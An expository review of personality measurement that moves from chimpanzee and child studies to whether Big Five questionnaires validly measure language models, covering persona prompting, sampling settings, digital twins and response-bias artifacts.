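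Samuel Gosling and Oliver John reviewed studies of 12 species in 1999. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness appeared in most of the species, but a separate conscientiousness factor appeared only in chimpanzees. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have since found something like it in Asian elephants.

Uher and Asendorpf (2008) describe the standard objection that raters may agree because they share a theory of personality. If two keepers both assume that big males are bold, they will agree about every big male, whatever the animals do. The dominance factor counts somewhat against this, since raters who simply projected human personality onto chimpanzees would have had little reason to produce it. Stronger evidence comes from studies of bonobos. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are,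 yet Altschul and colleagues report that similar studies of them found almost no sign of extraversion or neuroticism factors.

Agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate, so researchers also compared ratings with behaviour. In 2003, Gosling, Virginia Kwan and John had owners and acquaintances rate dogs, then had strangers watch each dog go through a series of tests in a park. The owners' ratings corresponded to the strangers' about as well as comparable judgements of people did. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* cites several studies in which ratings of chimpanzees predicted behaviour measured later.

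Altschul and colleagues compared personality ratings of captive chimpanzees with the animals' later survival, which the raters could not have known. They followed 538 chimpanzees for 7 to 24 years after the ratings, and 187 died. Among males, each standard-deviation increase in agreeableness was associated with a 34% lower risk of dying at a given age. This is modest support for the ratings' validity, because the researchers tested six traits in each sex and found only one other association. More open females lived longer, but this result was no longer significant after they adjusted the ratings for age. Conscientiousness, which is associated with longer life in people, had no detectable association with survival in the chimpanzees, possibly because keepers look after the animals' health, so a careful chimpanzee gains little.

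The ratings are also fairly stable. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* reports that the relative positions of 51 animals held up reasonably well over an average of 6.8 years.

### Young children

Five-year-olds can talk about themselves, but most can't use a five-point scale or a written questionnaire. The Berkeley Puppet Interview instead uses two hand puppets that make opposite statements, such as "I have lots of friends" and "I don't have lots of friends", and then ask about the child. The child can answer in words or point to a puppet. The University of Oregon's *Berkeley Puppet Interview (BPI)* gives the age range as 4 to 8 and counts more than 100 published studies using the interview.

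The puppets present both ends of the trait together, so a child who tends to say yes has no single statement to agree with. This matters more for children than for adults. Soto, John and colleagues (2008) analysed self-reports from people aged 10 to 20 and found that the younger ones differed greatly from one another in acquiescence, which markedly affected the scales. If some children agree with nearly everything and others with very little, "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" can correlate positively even though they are opposites.

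In 2005 Jeffrey Measelle, John and colleagues reported on interviews in which they used puppets to question the same children at ages 5, 6 and 7. They compared the children's answers with reports from parents and teachers and found some agreement. This suggests that young children can give usable evidence about themselves if the interviewer asks in a form they can manage.

### Which respondent is the language model?

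Language models, by contrast, handle the wording of items easily, but it is doubtful whether they meet the other three conditions. A new conversation normally contains no record of how the model behaved in earlier ones, so its answer to "Is talkative" has to come from its training or the prompt. *Persistence* is uncertain too, because a company can change the model behind a product name. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that such changes can go unannounced, and that studies of models as survey respondents usually report only one version of each model.

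It is also unclear who the respondent is. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each answer draws a new individual. In practice researchers have three main choices:

- **The model under its default prompt.** GPT-4 is one respondent and Llama 2 is another.
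- **One sampled run.** Each time the model completes the questionnaire, the result counts as a new respondent.
- **A persona.** The respondent is a character that a persona prompt describes, such as a shy librarian, and one model can supply hundreds of them.

The choice determines what reliability means. Suppose a researcher gives an extraversion scale twice to each of three models, and twice to each of three personas on a single model. The scores below are invented.

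| Respondent | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Model C | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Shy librarian | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Schoolteacher | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Stand-up comedian | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Every score moves by exactly 0.2 points, but the retest correlation is 0 for the three models and .99 for the three personas, because the personas' scores are much further apart. The researcher created those differences by writing the prompts. High reliability for personas therefore shows that the model follows descriptions consistently, but does not show whether the model has a lasting character of its own.

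If each run is a respondent, Model A's scores of 3.4 and 3.6 belong to two different respondents. Each can retake the test only within the same conversation, where its earlier answers are still in the model's context, so retest reliability has no clear meaning.

Personas can also be based on real people. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), each persona consisted of one real person's answers to every item of one questionnaire. The model then completed a different questionnaire in a fresh conversation, for 40 such people per pair of questionnaires. The differences between respondents therefore come from real people, and researchers can compare each simulated answer with the person's own. This tests how well a model predicts people rather than what the model itself is like.

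In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested 50 language models as respondents. Fifty is a lot of models but a small sample for factor analysis, given that the BFI alone has 44 items and the Berkeley comparison had 829 students.

Philosophers disagree about the unit as well. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self", including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the single instance and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the view that a mind is a character that one model sustains across many conversations. The main objection is that nothing psychological, such as memory, connects those conversations. A psychometric study doesn't have to resolve this dispute, but its statistics only make sense if the researcher chooses one unit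 and keeps to it.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

The researcher sends a language model a prompt with the instructions, an item and the response scale, and asks for a single number. Several settings affect the result.

**Separate or shared conversations.** Researchers can put each item in a new conversation, so that earlier items can't influence the answer, or ask them all in one. In a shared conversation the model sees the earlier items and its own answers, as a person filling in a form does. It may then look consistent only because it continues the pattern of those answers. Sühr and colleagues tried both methods with the BFI-2. When Llama 2 answered with personas, the items loaded more strongly on the factors in the shared conversation than in separate ones.

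Researchers who treat each run of a language model as a respondent have a problem if they ask every item in a fresh conversation. With the same prompt and no persona, the model's answers to "Is talkative" and "Is outgoing, sociable" are statistically independent, so the expected correlation between the items across runs is zero. The expected alpha is also zero, however extraverted the model's average answers are.

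**Sampled text or probabilities.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can record the number it picks, or they can read the probabilities of the five answers directly where the provider makes them available. Suppose that the probabilities for 1 to 5 are .05, .10, .20, .45 and .20. The mean answer is then

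(1 × .05) + (2 × .10) + (3 × .20) + (4 × .45) + (5 × .20) = 3.65

A single sampled answer would be a 4 less than half the time. Reading the probability of each answer directly removes this sampling noise. Doing so is harder with models that write out their reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on what they wrote.

**Temperature** controls how strongly the program favours likely answers. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 1.0 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the program squares them before rescaling, which raises the chance of a 4 in the example from 45% to 69%. At 0 it always picks the most likely answer, so near-perfect agreement between two identical administrations reflects the setting more than any trait.

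Plisiecki and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0 because random noise tends to weaken correlations between items, which made the shared pattern they were looking for harder to find. When Sühr and colleagues used no personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis even at higher temperatures. They got around this by setting the first answer to each of the five options in turn and letting the model answer the other 59 items.

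A language model may reply that it is an AI and has no feelings instead of giving a number. Plisiecki and colleagues treated unusable answers as missing. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* restricted the output to the response scale, so the model could not decline. Either method can distort a score. If a model skips mainly the items about emotion, its neuroticism score will be based only on the remaining items, and a forced number may be no more informative than a random one.

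### Six features of personality

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) argues that Big Five tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality in language models. It takes six criteria from psychologists' definitions of a trait: a trait is internal, stable over time, consistent across situations and different between individuals, and it influences behaviour and describes it usefully. The paper reviews the research on models and concludes that they do not fully meet any of the six.

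"Fully" is a demanding standard, and people wouldn't meet it either. Their retest correlations are well below 1, and their trait scores predict single acts only weakly. The argument works only if models fall clearly short of people, and Zierahn and colleagues found too little evidence to judge this for some features. They call the research on stability over time, for example, "insufficient and inconclusive", so models may or may not have that feature.

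The same weights produce a language model's probability distribution over words every time, so its answers have an internal source even if, as one view holds, they mainly reflect that distribution. The better question is whether the weights contain anything that works like a trait across many situations. *Where is the Mind?* discusses "persona regions", patterns in a model's internal activity that go with particular characters, as candidates. According to *This Is So Claude!*, the philosophers who connect these regions to traits regard the evidence as preliminary.

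Zierahn and colleagues use two kinds of evidence to argue that language models lack *consistency across situations*. The first is that models take on whatever personality a prompt assigns. This is weak evidence, since people can also fake a personality on request and nobody concludes that they have none. The second is that scores shift with small changes of wording, which is a much more serious problem because an instruction to act a part can't explain these shifts.

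*Differences between individuals* can exist among language models even though most describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious, open and calm. The 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested differed widely, even within one company. On the main dimension of difference, scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. The premise that models lack individual differences therefore looks too strong. But this doesn't show that the Big Five applies to them, because the dimension on which they differed spanned questionnaires for many different traits.

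Personality prompts change what language models write and how much risk they take, but Zierahn and colleagues cite other studies in which models' self-reports did not consistently predict honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that a fair test would average behaviour over many tasks, as Epstein did for people.

The remaining objection is that human trait words are not useful descriptions of models, and the chimpanzee studies are the best reply to it. King and Figueredo rated chimpanzees on human trait adjectives and found that most of the human structure carried over, with one additional factor. They had to collect ratings to learn this, and the same is true for models. Given the bonobo results, the answer for models could easily be different.

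The strongest general reply is that calling a model agreeable means only that it tends to produce warm, cooperative text, and implies nothing about feelings or inner traits. Zierahn and colleagues partly accept this functional view, since they recommend evaluating how models function and allow that personality tests might capture changeable patterns that matter to users. I think the view is defensible, but it makes the questionnaire harder to justify. If a score only summarises behaviour, justifying its use requires evidence that the answers match the behaviour.

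### Items that presuppose a body or a social life

Zierahn and colleagues cite "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" as items that don't apply to a language model. A model has no belongings, so the literal answer to the second item is 1. The item is reverse-keyed for conscientiousness, so the scorer converts that 1 to a 5, and the model appears tidy because the item doesn't apply to it.

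A similar problem arises if a model denies having feelings and therefore marks 1 for both "Worries a lot" and "Is relaxed, handles stress well". The BFI's neuroticism scale has five forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so a model that marks 1 throughout scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 8 = 2.5, which would look like the score of a fairly calm person.

Language models differ in how readily they claim to have experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues found that one dimension, which partly reflected this readiness, accounted for 47.1% of the variance in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. Three psychology interns rated the content of 300 items. The more an item concerned inner life, the more positively agreement with it tended to correlate with a model's position on the dimension (r = .23). The more socially desirable an item was, the more negative this correlation tended to be, and that pattern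 was stronger (r = −.39). Whether an item depended on specifically human circumstances made almost no difference (r = −.03), but the interns barely agreed on which items did, so this result can't rule out an effect.

When questionnaire items don't fit a language model, researchers can tell it to answer as a typical human. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, this reduced disagreement between models, especially on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. But the answers then describe a typical person as the model represents one. Researchers can also rewrite the items, much as primate researchers added behavioural definitions to their adjectives. For example, they could replace "I leave my belongings around" with "Gives well-organised answers", which makes sense for a model, but they could no longer compare the scores directly with human norms.

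## The case that models' scores can be reliable and valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to validate models' questionnaire scores. They put 18 language models through the checks that psychologists use on a new questionnaire, and concluded that some models' scores are reliable and valid under particular prompts. They call what they measure "synthetic" personality, to distinguish it from human personality. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in December 2025.

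### One model, 1,250 respondents

The respondents in this study are personas. Each prompt gives the model a short biography to match in its answers, then a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement", the item, and the response scale. The researchers took 50 biographies from PersonaChat, a collection of invented characters for training chatbots, and wrote five versions of the phrase and five of the scale. Combining these gives 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated response profiles.

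Each profile answered 419 items: the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item BFI, and 75 items from questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity, which give 11 more scores. Because the same profiles answered every item, the researchers could correlate scores on one questionnaire with scores on another, as John and colleagues did with their 829 students.

The researchers gave the model each item separately, without its earlier answers. For the PaLM models, they read the probability of every response option and recorded the most probable one. For the others, they used software that limits the output to the allowed options and picks the most likely one. Neither method involves random sampling, so all the variation between a model's profiles comes from the prompts.

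### The pass marks

| Property | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Alpha, omega and a third index, Guttman's lambda-6, all at least .70 |
| Convergent validity | IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait correlate at least .60 |
| Discriminant validity | On average, that correlation is at least .40 higher than the correlations with different traits |
| Criterion validity | The IPIP-NEO score correlates with the related scores in the same direction as in people, and at least as strongly |

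Lambda-6 depends on how well the other items predict each item. Serapio-García and colleagues count a trait as validly measured only if the model passes on every row.

The criterion test is easier to pass than it sounds, because each criterion is another questionnaire that the same model answers with the same biography in its prompt. For example, one test was whether higher extraversion scores went with higher scores for positive mood, and another was whether higher agreeableness scores went with lower scores for aggression.

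### Which models passed

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. The table gives results for ten of the 18 models, with sizes in billions of parameters (B) where developers have disclosed them. The last three columns are averages over the five traits, and the differences are subject to rounding.

| Model | Alphas, IPIP-NEO | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
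|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −.55 to .67 | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −.63 to .07 | .00 | .03 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .29 to .53 | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .76 to .85 | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .81 to .93 | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .75 to .93 | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .84 to .96 | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .95 to .98 | .90 | .39 | .51 |
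| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .88 to .95 | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .95 to .97 | .90 | .42 | .48 |

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. All six base models failed, and Flan-PaLM 8B did far better than a base model almost eight times as large. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. The range was already this wide in the first version of Serapio-García and colleagues' paper, from July 2023, where the average convergent correlation ran from .05 for base PaLM to .90 for Flan-PaLM 540B.

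The paper does not state how many models met every criterion. In its summary table, five models score at least .40 for discriminant validity: Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, a variant of the 62B model trained on more text, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. A more detailed table adds Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, with scores of .42 and .43 instead of the .39 and .38 in the summary. All seven passed on reliability and average convergence, and the researchers rated their criterion validity "neutral to good" or better. Five or seven of the 18 models therefore met every criterion, depending on the table, and perhaps fewer on a strict reading, because Mixtral's openness scores were only weakly to moderately related to creativity.

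GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why the discriminant test is needed. Its convergent correlation was high, at .84, but its scores for different traits correlated .55 on average. Even the models that passed had more overlap between traits than people do. The average correlation between traits was .39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and .19 for the Berkeley students.

The very high alphas also suggest that the models' personas have fewer small inconsistencies than people, who can, for example, be sociable but hate parties. An alpha of .97 on a 60-item scale implies a mean correlation between items of about .35, compared with .11 to .19 for people on the NEO-PI-R.

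### Shaping traits with adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues then tested whether they could set a persona's traits. They began with pairs of opposite adjectives from Goldberg's 1992 work, which also produced the TDA. A psychometrician added words for the IPIP-NEO facets that had no match, bringing the total to 104.

Qualifiers turn each pair into nine levels. At level 4 of extraversion, the persona is "a bit introverted", "a bit silent" and so on. Level 7 uses the plain words, such as "extraverted" and "talkative", and level 9 adds "extremely" to them. Each profile combined one of the 50 biographies with a description of one trait at one level, which gave 5 × 9 × 50 = 2,250 profiles.

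In 11 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the rank correlation between the requested trait level and the IPIP-NEO score averaged at least .80 over the five traits. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, nearly the whole scale, while Mistral 7B Instruct's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Even for Flan-PaLM 540B, which had the best result, the average distance between scores at the lowest and highest settings fell from 3.67 points to 2.53.

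The researchers treat this as further evidence of validity, and it does show that the scores change in response to the right words. But some of those words closely resemble the wording of the items. When a prompt calls the persona "cooperative", for example, a model needs little more than reading comprehension to agree with the item "I value cooperation over competition".

### What differs between the profiles

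The scores differ because the prompts do, as they would with any personas. Most of the biographies are about jobs, pets and food, but some describe traits directly. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. Another says people notice how organised she is, and a third rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety. A model that uses this information will give the shy character low extraversion scores on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, whatever its own tendencies are.

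The sample also has fewer than 1,250 distinct respondents, because each of the 50 biographies appears 25 times with small changes of wording. Serapio-García and colleagues give this repetition as one reason for not relying on factor analysis. The high correlations would probably remain high if each biography were counted only once, though. With only 50 independent respondents, a correlation of .90 would have a 95% confidence interval of about .83 to .94.

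A more serious problem is that correlations don't depend on averages. If all of GPT-4o's agreeableness scores rose by half a point, alpha and the convergent correlation would stay the same. But asking whether GPT-4o is an agreeable model means asking about its typical score and how that compares with other models' scores.

The Flan-PaLM results suggest that evidence about a model's personas doesn't apply to comparisons between models. The median agreeableness score on the BFI rose with model size, from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89, but on the IPIP-NEO only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably. The two questionnaires therefore give different results on whether larger models are more agreeable, even though they rank each large model's personas in nearly the same order. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but comparisons like this would test whether a model has traits of its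 own.

### Knowing which answers go together

A model can play a character consistently without seeing its earlier answers. One plausible explanation is that it has learned from text which answers tend to go together in people.

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, tested this knowledge directly. They took 249 pairs of items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged", whose correlations were known from a very large human sample. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields to predict the correlations.

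| Who predicted | Mean error of individual predictions | Correlation of pooled predictions with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | .88 |
| Academics | .20 | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | .80 |

GPT-4o had a smaller average error than about 70% of the academics, and Claude 3 Opus a smaller one than about 95%. The models compare less well with people in the last column, which uses the median prediction for each pair, because pooling many people's guesses cancels out their individual mistakes, while pooling three runs of one model changes little. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models are good at judging how large such correlations usually are, and that people may be better at judging which are larger.

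This knowledge could produce most of the results that Serapio-García and colleagues report. Given a shy character, a model that has learned how shyness relates to other answers can give low ratings to "I am the life of the party" on one questionnaire, "Is talkative" on another and positive mood on a third. Alpha, the convergent correlation and the criterion correlation would all rise, even if the model had no extraversion of its own.

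Schoenegger and colleagues asked models to predict correlations, using a long prompt that called for careful reasoning. Answering an item is a different task, but models seem to use their knowledge of correlations there too. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them answer nine other questionnaires as those people. The models' answers reproduced the pattern of correlations among the scales with high accuracy.

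The base models learned from much the same text as the tuned versions, so they presumably know a good deal about how traits go together, yet their scores were close to random or worse. Knowledge of people is therefore not enough, and the model must also apply it to the character in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models emulate personality. If so, a high convergent correlation partly measures ability.

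### The reply from social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism and added a writing task to check that the agreement did not come only from using questionnaires throughout. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

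The largest model of each family received the same 2,250 descriptions as in the shaping experiment and wrote Facebook status updates as each character. Apply Magic Sauce, a separate program trained on real people's posts, then estimated the Big Five from the text. The models' IPIP-NEO scores correlated .67 with these estimates on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

Status updates have no response scale, so this result can't be explained by how the model uses one. It could still be explained by the prompt, which contains the words "extremely talkative" both when the model fills in the questionnaire and when it writes the updates.

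A rough calculation suggests that the level requested in the prompt could account for the correlation between the questionnaire scores and the estimates from the posts. If the requested level were the only link between them, their correlation would equal the level's correlation with the scores multiplied by its correlation with the estimates. These average .97 and .82 for GPT-4o, giving a product of .79, and .96 and .68 for Flan-PaLM 540B, giving .65. The mean product for the four models is .73, slightly more than the observed correlation of .67. The match is only approximate because the figures come from somewhat different sets of profiles, but the questionnaire need not add anything to what the prompt already specifies.

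The experiment is still useful for building characters, because it shows that a persona with a high extraversion score will probably also write like an extravert. A test of the model's own traits would have to leave out the persona descriptions and compare the model's default answers with its default behaviour.

### Imitating particular people

Models that play described characters well might also reproduce real people's answers. This is a harder test, because real people don't follow the usual pattern exactly. It also helps show where the information in the scores comes from.

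Ordinary conversation gives a model little information about the speaker's personality. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' predictions with people's answers to the ten-item BFI. The best correlation for GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest model, was .27 on a single item. For the item "Is outgoing, sociable", all the models' predictions correlated negatively with people's answers.

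Facebook posts were not much better. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three small open models answer the BFI-2 as each of 125 Facebook users. As a control, they also ran the models without any posts. GPT-4's average error on openness was .50 points with the posts and .58 without them. But two of the small models had an error of only .47 without the posts. Those two models gave fairly high openness scores to everybody, and most of these users were fairly open.

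The errors were largest for unusual people. Given the posts, GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model can therefore have a low average error even if it describes nearly everyone as the same sort of person.

Interviews designed to bring out personality work considerably better. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) asked 357 people 32 questions in interviews that lasted about 34 minutes per person. Seven models read the transcripts and answered the BFI-2 as those people. The models' answers correlated with the people's own at an average of .43 to .52, depending on the model. That is about as high as the agreement between a person and one friend, estimated earlier at .43 for the BFI. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the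 interview, like the questionnaire, is a self-description.

Wang and colleagues also compared simulated populations with 1,559 real adults. Personas based on interviews matched the variety of real people far more closely than personas based on PersonaChat biographies or trait adjectives, the two methods that Serapio-García and colleagues used. The same models could therefore have quite different alphas and convergent correlations with a more realistic set of personas.

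The difficulty remains with newer models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 Plus and gpt-oss-120b. Each model received a real person's earlier survey answers and other details, then completed a Big Five questionnaire as that person. The study correlated the real and simulated answers in two ways. A profile correlation uses one person's answers to all the items, and an item-level correlation uses everyone's answers to one item.

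Profile correlations were consistently higher, but they are also easier to achieve. Nearly everybody agrees more with "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" than with "Is sometimes rude to others". A model that gave the average person's answers for everyone would therefore have a fairly high profile correlation with most people, but its item-level correlations would show no ability to tell them apart.

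The content of the prompt mattered most. The models did best with all the available information, and almost as well with only the details most relevant to the Big Five. They did clearly worse with only demographic details, such as age and sex. Items also often loaded more strongly in the simulated answers than in the real ones, which fits the unusually high alphas of the earlier personas.

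## Response bias in language models' answers

When a model plays different characters, most of the differences in its scores come from the prompts. To learn whether models differ in personality, researchers have to compare their default answers, but these can also differ because of response biases unrelated to the items' content. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) estimated how much of the difference between models comes from these biases.

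### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the response scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and the sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed items, while a bias shifts both in the same direction.

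Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The expected means of the raw answers, before any reverse-scoring, are then:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates the bias, and adding the two eliminates the trait. This gives the estimates:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

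| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who answers by content | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A mixture of the two | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, the first two respondents would both score 4. The bias estimate uses the same logic as John and colleagues' check for acquiescence, which averages answers to pairs of BFI items with opposite meanings.

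### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a new conversation, at temperature zero and without a persona. The human answers came from an existing archive.

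If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with higher forward means will have lower reverse means, so the two means will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, and ignoring noise, the correlation is:

r = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

Rearranging this gives (1 + r) / 2 as the share of the variance that comes from bias. For neuroticism, r was +.68 in the models and −.82 in people. Bias therefore accounted for (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% of the variance between models and 9% between people.

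| Trait | Models | Models, without five constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |

Across the five traits, the share of bias ranged from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without them, the range for models is still about 78% to 87%.

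Larger open models were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and the amount of bias was weak (−.14 to −.25) and not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

### Biased, or merely alike?

Bias can account for a large share of the variance between models either because they differ a lot in bias or because they differ little in the trait. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of 4.5 and they differed slightly in bias. Nearly all the variation between them would come from bias, even though they all agreed with the kind statements and rejected the unkind ones.

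As a group, the 56 models have trait estimates near the midpoint of 3 on all five traits, rather than a shared high level of agreeableness or conscientiousness. These estimates are hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the items gets exactly 3, and so does one that describes itself as moderately agreeable.

For the proprietary models, their similarity to one another probably explains more of the result. Their typical bias was about the same size as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion, and in between for neuroticism. Yet their forward and reverse means correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open models. In people, the trait variance for agreeableness is more than five times the bias variance. If these models' bias is roughly the same size as people's and the correlation is positive, their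 trait variance must be smaller than their bias variance. Their agreeableness would then vary less than half as much as people's, in standard deviations. This inference is rough because there are only ten models.

Most of the response bias cancels out in the IPIP-NEO's neuroticism score because the scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. A bias of one point changes the score by only (33 − 27) / 60 = 0.1 points, so the 84% figure can't be applied to the difference between two models' neuroticism scores. Once the bias cancels, little difference between models is left to measure. On an unbalanced scale, the bias would remain in the score, and researchers could easily mistake it for a trait.

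Meyer and colleagues also compared scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items across personality and risk measures. The average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person. The last figure understates how biased individuals are, because biases in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Meyer and colleagues used it because averaging also removes random noise, which models have little of at temperature zero.

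### Models lean in both directions

Some of the 56 models tend towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, whereas Sühr and colleagues had earlier described an agree bias in models' answers to the BFI-2. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found biases in both directions, with some models strongly favouring "yes" and others "no".

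Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement.

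The models' answers to the English questions look like a tendency to disagree, the opposite of acquiescence. With both the "agree" and the "disagree" wording, all five models rejected the first option more often than in the neutral version. For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option on 2,915 of the 3,394 neutral questions. If it had answered consistently, it would have said "no" to "Do you disagree?" just as often, but it did so only 1,390 times. The German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern.

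Language models also differ in ways that response bias does not explain. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. All the models rated the same words, and each rating was repeated five times, so the researchers could separate a model's general tendency to rate high or low from differences specific to particular words, and those differences from random noise. The word-specific differences made up 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's word-specific differences on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings.

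Models differ from one another in consistent ways. But rating words is a different task from describing oneself, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences between models predict anything about their behaviour.

### Why biased answers can look reliable

Suppose several models have exactly the same trait, and their differences in bias have the same variance as the noise. Any two forward-keyed items will then correlate .50, because a model that leans towards high answers gives them to both. After reverse-scoring, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item will correlate −.50, because the bias raises one score and lowers the other. For a ten-item scale, the usual formula gives these alphas:

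| Reverse-keyed items | Mean correlation between items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .91 |
| 2 | .14 | .63 |
| 5 | −.06 | −1.11 |

The models are identical in all three rows, and none of the alphas reflects a trait, although an alpha of .91 would normally count as excellent. The negative alpha in the last row means that, on average, the items' scores move in opposite directions.

Meyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern in models' real answers. Their 29 instruments were the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks that measure risk-taking. The share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument correlated with the mean correlation between its items at −.95 in models and −.41 in people. When few or no items were reverse-keyed, the models' alphas were .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the mean correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −.52 on one task.

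Tasks can be unbalanced too. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk.

The pattern held across all ten prompting methods Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −.83 to −.95, and was about as strong in large models as in small ones. Trouble with negation ("I don't worry") does not explain it either, since leaving out negated items hardly changed the results for the Big Five. Some of the 29 instruments are facets of the same questionnaire, so they are not fully independent, but the gap between models and people is too wide for that to matter much.

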